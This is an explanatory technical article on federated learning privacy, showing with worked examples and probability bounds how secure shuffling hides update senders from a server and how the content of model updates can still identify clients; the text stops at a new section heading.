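# Secure shuffling in federated learning: what it hides from the server and why update fingerprints can defeat it

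## Federated learning, model updates and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners. Each device or institution that holds data, such as a phone, hospital or bank, is called a client. In each round of training, a central server sends the clients the current model, each client trains it on its own data and sends back the change, and the server combines the changes into a new model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the algorithm on which much later work builds. Within a few years, Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in the classifier behind "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

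Raw data stays on the client, which sends the server an update in each round, a vector of gradients or changed parameters. Because the client computes the update from its data, the update contains some information about that data. To limit what the server learns, clients can add noise to their updates or use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. They can also send their updates through a secure shuffler, which delivers them to the server in random order and without the senders' names. How much the shuffler helps depends on what an update reveals by itself.

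### One round with three clients

A keyboard app might use a model with two parameters, w₁ for the word "match" and w₂ for the word "clinic", to guess whether a message should end with an emoji. The model gives each message a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the message contains "match" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for "clinic". The right answer y is 1 if the user added an emoji and 0 if not. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for one message is (score − y) · (x₁, x₂), and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

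The server starts the round by sending the model (0.5, 0.5) to three clients. Each client averages the gradient over its own messages, takes one step with a step size of 0.4, and sends back the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.

| Client | Messages it holds | Average gradient | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | five with "match", all with an emoji | (−0.5, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| B | one with "clinic", no emoji | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.2) |
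| C | two like A's and two like B's | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0.1, −0.1) |

The server then averages the updates, weighting each client k's update by n_k/n, the client's share of all the examples. Here the shares are 5/10, 1/10 and 4/10, so the average is 0.5 · (0.2, 0) + 0.1 · (0, −0.2) + 0.4 · (0.1, −0.1) = (0.14, −0.06). The next round starts from the new model, (0.64, 0.44).

With a single step per client, this is the special case that McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD. In full federated averaging, a client makes several passes over its data in small batches before sending its update. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. Real updates are also much longer. One of their small image classifiers has 1,663,370 parameters, and an update has one entry for each.

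### What the server can read in an update

Client B's update has a non-zero second entry, so B must have typed "clinic". McMahan and colleagues themselves noted in a footnote that when each feature is a word, the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words the user has entered. They defended the method by arguing that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less. That is true, but an update can still contain a lot of information, and Avent and colleagues concede that the basic method offers "no formal guarantee of privacy".

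Dense neural networks also leak training examples, though less obviously. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input x by weights and adds a bias. For a single example, the gradient of one neuron's weights is c · x and the gradient of its bias is c, for some number c. Dividing the first by the second recovers x exactly. Over a batch, the gradients from each example are added together, so the division gives a blend of examples unless only one of them activated that neuron.

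Two well-known kinds of attack exploit such leaks. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in a client's training data. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with nearly 100% accuracy in most of their tests, using one round of gradients, in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*. Data reconstruction recovers the records themselves. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered about 95% of a batch of 128 ImageNet pictures from one gradient of an untrained two-layer network, but only 18% of a batch of 256, in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. Both results are for FedSGD, where the server receives the gradient of a single batch. Federated averaging combines many gradients into one update, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave it to future work.

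The attacker in both experiments is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. A malicious server could send out a model rigged to make the clients' gradients easier to invert. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that such tampering is often easy to detect, whereas an honest-but-curious server does nothing a client could notice. Other clients can also be curious, but in the threat model of *United We Defend* (2026) they receive only the global model, while the server receives each client's parameters separately.

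Some newer systems change what the server's operator can see. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed defining the field by privacy principles instead of a fixed division of work between client and server. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system Google has since built on trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code they run. The question of what a shuffler hides arises in the older arrangement, where the server can read the updates it receives.

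### Clients whose data differ

In the toy example, A writes about matches and B about a clinic. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Federated data is usually non-IID because each client i has its own distribution P_i(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. Avent and colleagues classify the ways two clients can differ. For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths, and almost all photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or zoos. People in different regions complete the same sentence differently, and some clients hold far more data than others.

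If the data were IID, two clients' updates would differ only because each client happened to collect different examples, and the difference would shrink as their datasets grew. With non-IID data it does not shrink, because additional messages from A are still about matches. A fingerprint is a pattern in the content of an update that sets its sender apart from other clients, and non-IID data should produce the strongest fingerprints. Their strength in real use is harder to judge. Most experiments create non-IID data by dividing a standard dataset according to its labels, and Avent and colleagues count the differences between real clients' datasets as an open question. Results for attacks on artificially divided data may therefore not hold for real clients.

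How hard it is to trace an unsigned update to its sender also depends heavily on who the clients are. In cross-silo learning, a few institutions train together, typically 2 to 100 by Avent and colleagues' count. They are nearly always online, are identified to the server by name, and can each take part in every round. Cross-device learning draws on a population of a million to ten billion phones or other devices. For each round, the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably take part once. So if ten hospitals train together, an unsigned update from one of them may have nine other possible senders, and the same hospitals return round after round. An update from a phone has many more possible senders, and the phone may never return.

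### Differential privacy

Differential privacy supplies the formal guarantee that plain federated learning lacks. It applies to a randomised algorithm M, one that adds noise somewhere, and to pairs of adjacent datasets D and D′, which are identical except for one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

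S can be any event an observer might look for, such as the published model having w₂ below 0.45. When δ = 0, the one unit of data can multiply the probability of that event by at most e^ε. This factor is 1 at ε = 0, where the output does not depend on the unit, and rises to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. The output can also multiply an observer's prior odds on D against D′ by at most e^ε. Someone who starts at fifty-fifty can therefore end up at most 73% sure when ε = 1, but 99.3% sure when ε = 5. A nonzero δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the bound. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) set it to one in ten million in one of their experiments in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*.

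The usual method is to limit how much one unit can contribute and then add noise in proportion to that limit. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), a method for institutions that hold tables of records, shortens each client's update to a maximum length S. The server sums the shortened updates, adds Gaussian noise scaled to S, and applies the noisy average to the model. Each further round reveals a little more, so the ε of a whole training run is larger than that of one round. Much of the technical work is in finding a tight bound on the total.

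In this method the server adds the noise, so it first receives every update without noise. This form of differential privacy, called central differential privacy, protects clients from people who later obtain the model, but not from an honest-but-curious server.

Local differential privacy moves the noise to the client. Each client runs a randomised algorithm R on its own dataset and sends only the result. The guarantee has level ε0 if, for any two datasets D and D′ that the client might hold and any set S of messages,

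Pr[R(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε0 · Pr[R(D′) ∈ S].

Suppose client B only has to report whether it ever typed "clinic". If B tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4, a "yes" is three times as likely from a client that typed the word as from one that did not, so e^ε0 = 3 and ε0 is about 1.1. This makes the results less accurate, because every client adds its own noise, and the total noise in a sum over n clients is roughly √n times what a trusted server would have added. The deployments that Avent and colleagues list, at Google, Apple, Microsoft and Snap, all rely on very large numbers of reports, up to a billion in Snap's case. Shuffling can make the same noise give stronger privacy, an effect called amplification by shuffling.

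### One record or the whole dataset

Both definitions leave open what unit of data the noise must hide. Adjacent datasets differ in one training example under record-level protection, and in all of one client's data under client-level protection.

*DP-BREM* (2023) assigns client-level protection to phones, since a phone usually holds one person's data, and record-level protection to institutions, where each record belongs to a different person. Liu and colleagues also argue for record-level protection when hospitals, banks or schools train together. They reason that the people who need protection are the patients, customers and students, and that the law may even require the institutions to disclose that they take part. This is reasonable for the patients, but it does not hide the fingerprint in the hospital's updates.

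In the toy model, deleting any one of client A's five messages leaves the average gradient at (−0.5, 0) and the update at (0.2, 0). The update has no trace of that particular message, but anyone who sees it can tell that A's messages are about matches. A record-level guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. At ε = 1, the bound for A's five messages together is a factor of e^5, or about 148. For a hospital with a thousand patient records, it is a factor of e^1000, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

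Melis, Song and colleagues made this distinction early, in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018). They wrote that record-level protection limits membership inference but does not stop an attacker from inferring properties that a whole group of records shares. One of their examples is the authorship of the texts a participant trains on, which is very close to a fingerprint. Client-level protection would limit all of their attacks, but they knew of no way to combine it with an accurate model when there are few participants, and training failed to converge when they tried. More recent work still conflates the two aims. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes that updates could reveal that a client site has unusually high failure rates, which is a fact about the whole site, but then sets out to protect individual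 records.

Noise can hide an institution's fingerprint from the server only if it is added before the server receives the update and protects the whole institution rather than single records. Liu and colleagues have every institution add noise during its own training, so the server never receives a noise-free update, but the guarantee covers only one record at a time. *Fed-IGTD* covers the whole institution, but the server adds the noise.

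Removing the names from the updates looks much less demanding than either. McMahan and colleagues remarked in 2016 that the averaging step does not require the source of an update, so clients could send theirs through a mix network such as Tor or through a trusted third party. In the toy round, the server would then receive (0, −0.2), (0.2, 0) and (0.1, −0.1) in random order, each with its number of examples, and would compute the same model, (0.64, 0.44). It would not have the senders' names, but it could still read every update and learn that one client had typed "clinic" and that another had trained only on messages about matches.

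## What a secure shuffler does and what it leaves visible

Avent and colleagues define a secure shuffler as one that reveals to the server only an unordered collection of the clients' messages. The server cannot link any message to its sender "beyond the information contained in the message itself".

How much privacy a secure shuffler gives depends almost entirely on the contents of the messages, which it leaves visible. If every client sends a single "yes" or "no", all the yeses look alike, so the server learns how many clients answered yes but not which ones. But when an update has 1.7 million entries, two clients will almost never send the same one, and the entries depend on the sender's data. The server may therefore recognise the sender by reading the update, even if the shuffler works exactly as defined.

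### The permutation

Let client i send the message m_i = (u_i, n_i), where u_i is its update and n_i its number of examples. The shuffler draws a permutation π of the numbers 1 to n, with all n! orders equally likely, keeps it secret and outputs

S(m_1, …, m_n) = (m_π(1), …, m_π(n)).

*Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi, 2025) defines the shuffle the same way, except that clients add noise before sending their messages. A message's place in the list carries no information. If clients 1 and 2 had swapped messages, the server would receive the same lists with the same probabilities.

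The trained model does not change either. The server computes

Σ_j n_π(j) u_π(j) / Σ_j n_π(j).

As j runs over the places in the list, π(j) runs over every client exactly once, so both sums have the same terms as before in a different order. This is why the toy round gave the same model without the names. Shuffling would break only methods in which the server treats clients individually, for instance by keeping a separate model for each.

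The example counts weaken this scheme because a hospital that trains on 41,237 records in every round can be recognized by that number, whatever its updates contain. To avoid this, each client can send n_i u_i and n_i as separate messages. The shuffler can then permute the two lists independently, and the server can divide the sum of the n_i u_i by the sum of the n_i. In the toy round, the server adds (1, 0) + (0, −0.2) + (0.4, −0.4) = (1.4, −0.6) and divides by 10. Clients with more data will still tend to send larger vectors, so the server may be able to guess roughly how much data a client has.

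### From anonymous email to Prochlo

The idea comes from email. *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1979; published in a journal in 1981) describes a way to hide who is writing to whom on a network that anyone might be watching, without a single authority that everybody has to trust. The design relies on a relay called a mix, which collects a batch of encrypted messages, removes a layer of encryption from each and sends them on in a different order. Someone watching the relay sees messages go in and come out but cannot pair them up.

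A sender's anonymity set is the group of users who could have sent a given message. *DP-Cryptography* (2020) gives the usual rule that a larger set means more privacy. This holds as long as the messages themselves don't hint at who sent them. For example, if only one of a thousand keyboard users writes in Finnish, the size of the set gives that user little privacy.

In *Prochlo*, Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) at Google adapted the mix to data collection. They had spent three years running RAPPOR, which gathered statistics from the Chrome browser under local differential privacy, and found that the noise hid too much. Even with a billion reports, the server could miss a signal present in up to a million of them. Their design, Encode-Shuffle-Analyze, put a shuffler between the users and the analyst so that users could add less noise, or sometimes none.

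In this design, an encoder on the user's device removes identifiers, breaks the data into fragments or adds noise, and encrypts the result. The shuffler removes IP addresses and arrival times, waits for a large batch, discards any kind of report that too few users have sent, and puts the rest in random order. The analyser then decrypts the reports and computes the statistics. Prochlo is Google's hardened implementation of the design.

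The shuffler discards rare reports because, as Bittau and colleagues write, even "stripped and shuffled data items may identify a client due to uniqueness." Their example is a report about an app that someone has just written. Each report therefore carries a crowd ID, such as the app's name, and the shuffler drops any crowd with fewer than, say, 10 reports.

Fragmenting the data deals with the same problem. Bittau and colleagues trained a model to predict which YouTube video a user would watch next. A long viewing history drawn from half a million videos is close to unique, so the encoder split each history into separate runs of a few views. With runs of three, the model kept about 90% of the accuracy of one trained without privacy protections.

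Neither remedy is easy to apply to federated learning. Since no two clients send the same update, a rule that drops everything rare would drop every update. The shuffler could form crowds by another attribute, such as the user's language, but updates from people who share a language can still differ in every other way. Cutting updates into pieces is possible, but it changes what the clients send and what the shuffler handles.

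Most later theory dropped these extra steps. Murakami and colleagues report that most existing work assumes a shuffler that only shuffles, which they call the pure shuffle model. The "shuffler" in a federated learning paper may therefore do much less than the one Google built in 2017.

### Three ways to build a shuffler

The simplest shuffler is an independent organisation that clients trust not to work with the server. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. A round then goes as follows:

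1. The client encrypts its update with the server's public key, and encrypts the result again with the shuffler's public key.
2. The shuffler receives the package and removes the outer layer. It can see the sender's address but cannot open the inner layer.
3. When all the updates of the round are in, the shuffler deletes the addresses and arrival times, puts the packages in random order and sends them on.
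4. The server removes the inner layer and reads the updates.

The two layers divide the knowledge between the two parties.

| Who is looking | Sees who sent something | Reads the updates | Can match update to sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone watching the client's connection | yes | no | no |
| The shuffler | yes | no | no |
| The server | only if it chose the clients itself | yes | only from the content |
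| The shuffler and the server together | yes | yes | yes |

A chain of mixes spreads the trust over several organisations. With three mixes, the client wraps its message in three extra layers of encryption, and each mix removes one, shuffles the batch and passes it on. The server receives the messages in an order that combines three permutations, π₁, π₂ and π₃. Suppose the operators of the first and third mixes reveal π₁ and π₃ to the server, but π₂ stays secret. Exactly one π₂ produces each possible overall order. Since all choices of π₂ are equally likely, all overall orders are too, and knowing π₁ and π₃ doesn't help the server infer the order. One honest mix is therefore enough, provided that the others pass the messages on unaltered. A verifiable mix network requires each mix to prove that it did so.

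Trusted hardware lets the company that runs the server also run the shuffler. Prochlo used Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment. When the shuffling program starts, it creates a key pair, and the processor signs a statement that a sealed program with this exact code published this public key. The client encrypts its report with the public key only after checking that the code matches a known shuffler and that the signature traces back to Intel.

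The sealed memory held only 92 MB, so most of the reports had to sit encrypted in ordinary memory. The operator could not read them there but could watch which ones the program fetched and where it wrote them back, and might reconstruct the permutation from that. Bittau and colleagues designed the Stash Shuffle algorithm to prevent this. It reads the reports in small buckets and sends the same number of items from every input bucket to every output bucket. It makes up any shortfall with dummy reports and keeps any surplus in sealed memory until there is room. It then shuffles the items within each output bucket and discards the dummies. The operator sees the same traffic whatever the permutation. Shuffling ten million reports took 738 seconds on a single thread, and 200 million took 4.1 hours.

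Those reports were 318 bytes each. An update from the small image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters takes about 6.7 MB at four bytes per parameter, roughly 20,000 times as much. Prochlo's sealed memory would have held 13 such updates. More recent hardware may have more room, but Avent and colleagues also warn that it is hard to rule out every side channel, meaning leaks through routes such as timing and memory access.

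Working systems of this kind mostly carry messages or usage statistics. Avent and colleagues name Tor as the large-scale deployment of mix networks, and Nym, a newer mix network, released new software versions in 2025. Google began releasing Prochlo's code in 2017, along with Cobalt, which implements the same design for its Fuchsia operating system. Research on the shuffle model often still assumes that the shuffler can be trusted. Murakami and colleagues, for example, assumed in 2025 that it follows the protocol and does not collude with the server, and they left trusted hardware and cryptographic replacements to future work.

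Federated learning has not made more use of trusted hardware for shuffling, perhaps because hardware that clients trust to shuffle their updates could add them up instead. The server would then not need to see any individual update. A shuffler makes more sense when the server has a reason to inspect updates individually, for example to catch a client that sends corrupted ones.

### How the protection fails

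If the shuffler and the server collude, they can match senders to decrypted updates, which removes the anonymity. Clients keep only the protection they applied themselves, such as noise, and would probably never notice the collusion. Murakami and colleagues suggest binding the two parties by contract, running them on trusted hardware, or replacing them with a cryptographic protocol among several parties. Clients also have to trust whoever wrote their software, because it contains the shuffler's key. If the company that runs the server also supplies the app, it can choose a shuffler it controls.

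The server can also collude with other clients. If B and C in the toy round tell the server what they sent, it can rule out (0, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.1), and the remaining update must be A's. In general, c colluding clients out of n reduce the anonymity set to n − c. This hardly matters among thousands of phones, but if eight of ten hospitals share their updates with the server, each remaining update could have come from only two hospitals.

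Murakami and colleagues report that when a million clients add noise, shuffling brings the privacy level to ε = 1.1, but if 100,000 of them collude with the server, it rises to 8.3. This jump overstates the damage because the theorem behind the numbers covers a given amount of noise only when there are enough users. In this example, a million is just enough and 900,000 is slightly too few, so the guarantee falls back to 8.3, the level each client's noise provides without shuffling. If the formula still applied at 900,000 users, it would again give about 1.1. There is no reason to think that the users' actual privacy drops as abruptly as the guarantee does.

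Fake clients are an easier way to get the same result, since the server does not have to persuade anyone. Bittau and colleagues mention an attack in which every other report in the victim's batch is fake, but they do not study defences against it. Federated learning is particularly exposed because the server normally chooses who takes part. A malicious server could invite one real phone and 999 simulated ones, then discard the 999 updates it already knows. A minimum batch size would not help, because the fakes count towards it. An honest-but-curious server would not do this, but clients facing a malicious one need some proof that the other clients are real. Ten hospitals that know each other can get this proof fairly easily, but it is much harder for phones.

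Murakami and colleagues have the shuffler discard some messages at random and add dummy messages, so a client's protection no longer depends on whether the other clients are honest. This works for counting items from a known list, because the server can subtract the expected number of dummies from each count. The method does not transfer directly to updates, because they do not come from a list of possible values.

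Timing can also reveal who sent an update. If the shuffler forwarded each update as it arrived, anyone watching the traffic in and out could match updates to senders, so the shuffler has to hold updates and release them together. Prochlo might hold reports for a day. Federated learning cannot wait that long, since 500 to 10,000 rounds at one a day would take between 16 months and 27 years. The shuffler has to release a batch after every round, so a client can hide only among the others in that round.

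Size is a similar problem, because encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. Clients often compress their updates, for instance by sending only the largest entries, and the compressed updates can differ in length. An observer could then follow an unusually long one through the shuffler. Padding every message to the same length prevents this but cancels some of the size reduction from compression.

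### Encryption, Tor and hidden participation

Encrypting updates in transit or removing clients' names from them does not replace a shuffler. Encryption in transit, the kind behind the padlock in a browser, keeps outsiders from reading an update on its way to the server. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is of little help when the server is the adversary, because the server decrypts the message. If the client's name is removed, the server still sees the IP address and time of arrival, and can use them to connect one update with the next.

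Tor hides the IP address by sending traffic through several relays. It does not collect a round's updates and release them in random order, so someone who can watch both ends may match updates to senders by timing. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues add that Tor's entry relays can see who the sender is, and that dishonest relays working together could trace a message's path. They argue that Tor and mix networks move the trust problem to someone else without solving it. I agree, but moving it can still be worthwhile if the new party has no interest in the data and no contact with the server.

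A shuffler does not hide a client's participation, at least not from the shuffler itself, and participation alone can be sensitive. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi (2025), in *AnoFel*, give the example of fitness-tracker data for a study of heart health among sexual minority adults, where the list of participants would reveal a great deal even if nobody saw an update.

In this system, a hospital, device maker or other source first certifies the client's dataset. The client registers by posting a commitment on a public bulletin board, which fixes the contents without revealing them. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that one of the approved sources signed the data without revealing which one. In each round, the client posts an encrypted update with another zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update comes from a registered client without revealing which one. A committee adds up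 the encrypted updates, mixes in noise and decrypts only the total. Nobody sees an individual update, so fingerprints are not exposed as they are after a shuffle.

Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi define anonymity through a game. The attacker names two honest clients, the system has one of them train, and the attacker must guess which one. They prove that the attacker can do only negligibly better than chance if at least two honest clients take part in every round and there are too few corrupt committee members to decrypt on their own. Certifying the datasets is meant to keep fake clients out. For an image task with 512 clients, a client needed about 8 seconds per round, 46% of which was due to the added protection.

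The proof does not cover the network. Someone watching a participant's internet connection could still see the traffic, so AnoFel would have to run over an anonymous channel. Clients that sit out a round would also have to send dummy messages, or an observer could tell that they had not taken part.

### The case that anonymity is enough

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that for many learning tasks, hiding the sender is enough to protect a client. They assume that the clients' data contain no names, pictures or other direct identifiers. Learning that somebody typed "clinic" then harms no one as long as nobody knows who typed it. It becomes dangerous when an attacker can combine it with other facts about the same person, such as where they live and when they work, until only one person fits. To do this, the attacker must be able to link updates from the same client. Otherwise, it has only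 unconnected facts about a large group of people.

The argument is most convincing for phones because they seldom return for another round, so the server may have no second update to combine with the first.

Anonymity also avoids the main drawbacks of the alternatives, because it preserves accuracy and lets the server inspect individual updates for sabotage. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite experiments in which differential privacy made models significantly less accurate even at ε between 30 and 100, where it guarantees little privacy. Secure aggregation preserves accuracy but prevents the server from inspecting individual updates. In their own tests, up to 40% of the clients conspired to make a digit classifier read 4s as 7s. The best defence was Krum, a rule that favours updates close to many others and therefore requires access to each one.

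One proposal avoids relying on an outside shuffler by having clients pass their updates to one another. A client that receives an update can submit it to the server or pass it on, so neither the server nor the next client knows whether the sender produced it. Clients that help others would earn a good reputation, which would make others more willing to help them. The proposal is only a sketch of a protocol and leaves open how to reward and punish clients without exposing them.

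Bittau and colleagues partly agree, writing that in many cases anonymity from shuffling together with fragmented data may be enough. The fragmentation is important because an ordinary update combines many facts about one client. In the toy round, C's update of (0.1, −0.1) shows that the same client typed both "match" and "clinic", so the server has part of a profile before it links any updates.

Inspecting updates for sabotage also puts privacy at risk. Krum rejects updates that differ from the rest, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues acknowledge that an odd update may come from an honest client with unusual data. The server can use the same comparison to pick out that client's fingerprint.

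The argument also assumes that the content of the updates does not link them. Mixing and forwarding remove the address and the arrival time but leave the content unchanged. If a hospital's patients give its updates the same unusual pattern in rounds 12 and 13, the server can link the two updates without knowing where either came from, and can keep adding to the profile in every later round. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues treat updates as unlinkable once the network no longer reveals the sender. They do not test whether the content links them, and later experiments suggest that it often does.

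## How likely the server is to match a message to a client

Probability theory can express exactly how strongly an update's content points to its sender. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, treat the problem as a guessing game in which one client is the target. The target draws its message at random from a distribution P, and each of the other n − 1 clients independently draws its message from a distribution Q. A shuffler puts the n messages in random order. The attacker, here the server, receives the shuffled list and guesses which position holds the target's message.

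The messages in this game are random only because the server can't predict exactly what each client will send, not because clients add noise for privacy. For example, a client's data may change between rounds, and training often processes examples in random order. The attacker knows P and Q in full and has unlimited computing power. A real server knows less, so the results are upper limits on how well it can match messages to clients.

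### The likelihood-ratio rule

Let z₁, …, z_n be the list the server receives and K the unknown place of the target's message. Before the server reads anything, each place has probability 1/n. If the target's message is at place k, then z_k came from P and all the others came from Q. The probability of receiving this particular list is then

P(z_k) · ∏_{j≠k} Q(z_j) = [P(z_k) / Q(z_k)] · ∏_j Q(z_j).

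The right-hand side multiplies and divides by Q(z_k), so that its product runs over all n messages and is the same for every k. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each place is proportional to its prior probability times this likelihood. The 1/n and the product cancel, leaving

Pr(K = k | z₁, …, z_n) = r(z_k) / (r(z₁) + … + r(z_n)), where r(z) = P(z)/Q(z).

The likelihood ratio r(z) is how many times more likely the target is to send the message z than another client is. The server's best guess at the target's message is the one with the highest ratio.

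Suppose the server in the toy round is looking for client A's message and knows that A sends (0.2, 0) in 90% of rounds, and (0, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.1) in 5% each. Any other client sends each of these three updates with probability 10%. Dividing A's probability by another client's gives a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 for (0.2, 0) and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for each of the other two. The probability that (0.2, 0) is A's is therefore 9/(9 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 90%, whereas a blind guess would be right a third of the time. If B had also sent (0.2, 0), each copy would have had a probability of 9/18.5, or 49%, of being A's.

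When P = Q, every ratio is 1 and the server's chance of a correct match is exactly 1/n. This holds even if every message is unique, because each client was equally likely to send any given message. A unique update is a fingerprint only if the server also knows something that makes the update more probable from one client than from another.

At the other extreme, only the target could have sent the message, so Q(z) is 0, the ratio is infinite and the match is certain. Su and colleagues give the example of an anonymous vote in which one voter is known to support A or B and nobody else supports either. Shuffling the ballots doesn't hide which of the two that voter chose.

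### What a larger crowd does

The rule gives the probability for one particular list. Averaged over all the lists the server might receive, the best guess is right with probability

α + M/n − ℓ(n).

Here α is the probability that the target sends a message that no other client could send, and M is the highest ratio among the messages that other clients could also send. The last term, ℓ(n), is never negative and shrinks faster than 1/n. In the example, α = 0 and M = 9.

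| Clients in the round | Blind guess | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

With 1,000 clients, about 100 others also send (0.2, 0), and the server can't tell their updates from A's. Its guesses are still nine times better than chance, but they are nearly always wrong.

Having more clients does not reduce α. If the only keyboard user who writes in Finnish does so in 30% of rounds, the server finds that user's update at least 30% of the time, even among a million clients.

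A very large M has almost the same effect. Su and colleagues show this with a scheme from password security, in which a website stores each user's real password among decoys to hide it from thieves. People favour a few popular passwords, while the decoys in this example are equally likely to be any password, so the popular ones have very large ratios. With 19 decoys, a thief's best guess is right about 37% of the time. Lowering this chance to below 20% takes a list of 150 passwords, and by the same formula, getting it below 10% takes about 1,500.

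### Information about the message's place

A second paper by the same authors measures how much the server learns about K. Su, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model*, use mutual information, which is the average drop in the server's uncertainty once it has read the list. With natural logarithms, the uncertainty starts at ln n. If P and Q stay fixed and Q gives some probability to everything the target might send, the information about K tends, as n grows, to

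D(P‖Q) = Σ_z P(z) · ln(P(z)/Q(z)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averaged over the messages the target sends. It is zero only when P = Q. In the example it is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln 0.5, or about 1.9. A crowd of 1,000 starts with an uncertainty of ln(1000) = 6.9. Subtracting 1.9 leaves 5.0, the same uncertainty as among about 150 equally likely clients. For a finite crowd, the information is slightly lower than the limit, here by about 0.004.

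Adding clients increases the server's initial uncertainty but does not reduce the information in the target's message. For the Finnish writer, that information grows with the number of clients, n, by about 0.3 · ln n, because in 30% of rounds the server finds the exact position of the writer's message regardless of how many clients there are.

The information can never exceed ln n, because the server starts with only that much uncertainty. By the likelihood-ratio rule, a divergence far above ln n means that the crowd is too small to hide the target. The ratio averages exactly 1 for a message drawn from Q, so the other clients' ratios add up to about n − 1 on average. The target's message stands out when its own ratio is well above n, which means that the logarithm of the ratio is well above ln n. The divergence is the average of this logarithm.

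### Why long updates are easy to match

Suppose each entry of an update varies from round to round with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation σ, and the mean of every entry is 0.1σ higher for the target than for the other clients. Someone guessing from a single entry whether it came from the target or another client, with both equally likely, would be right only 52% of the time.

For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ whose means differ by δ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). With δ = 0.1σ, that is 0.005 per entry. If the entries are independent, an update's probability is the product of its entries' probabilities, so the log ratios add, and so do the divergences. The total divergence is 0.5 for a hundred entries and 50 for ten thousand. The last column below applies the likelihood-ratio rule to a crowd of 1,000, for which ln n is 6.9.

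| Entries in the update | Divergence | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 50 | more than 99.99% |

The crowd would need around e^50 clients, or 5 followed by 21 zeros, to hide an update with a divergence of 50. The small image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters would have a divergence above 8,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the entries vary independently, both for the target and for everyone else. If every pair of entries instead had a correlation of just 0.01, all the entries would tend to rise and fall together slightly. A shift of 0.1σ in every entry would then look much like this ordinary shared variation, and the divergence for 10,000 entries would fall from 50 to 0.5. Adding more entries would hardly raise it. But if the target's shift were upwards in half the entries and downwards in the other half, it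 wouldn't resemble the shared variation, and the divergence would stay at about 50. Real gradients are correlated, for instance because all the weights of one neuron share a common factor. The example therefore shows how updates with many entries can become identifiable, but not how often real updates are.

The server also has to estimate the target's shifts. If it had only one earlier update from the target, its error on each shift would be about ten times the size of the shift. It could still subtract the average client's update from the old update and from each new one, multiply the old result by each new one entry by entry, and add up the products. With 10,000 independent entries, this would find the target among 1,000 clients only about 1.7% of the time, the same rate as if the server knew the shifts exactly for 100 entries. With 1.66 million entries, it would almost never fail. Having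 more entries can therefore make up for poor knowledge of the target, and measured attacks on real models make use of this.

### When the other clients also differ

In the game, all the other clients have the same distribution Q. With non-IID data, each client has its own distribution, so the server can also match by elimination. If it is certain that an update is B's, it can rule that update out for A. To find the exact probabilities, the server has to weigh every way of pairing messages with clients. A computer can check the roughly 3.6 million pairings for ten hospitals one by one, but the number of pairings for a thousand phones has more than 2,500 digits, which is too many to check this way.

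Su and colleagues avoid this calculation by counting only what the other clients have in common. Suppose one client sends "yes" 30% of the time and another 50%. Both send "yes" at least 30% of the time and "no" at least 50% of the time, so they behave like the same client for 80% of their messages. These messages hide the target, and Su and colleagues assume that the rest do not. Including a client that always sends "yes" would shrink the common part, so it is better to leave it out. The result is an upper limit on what the server learns, which is useful when the clients are similar. For long updates from very different clients, the common part can be close to zero, and the limit then guarantees almost nothing.

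Clients can make the distributions of their messages overlap by adding noise before sending them. If the noise provides local differential privacy at level ε0, the server's chance of finding the target's message among n clients' messages is at most e^ε0/n, whatever the clients' data.

### Learning a value without finding the message

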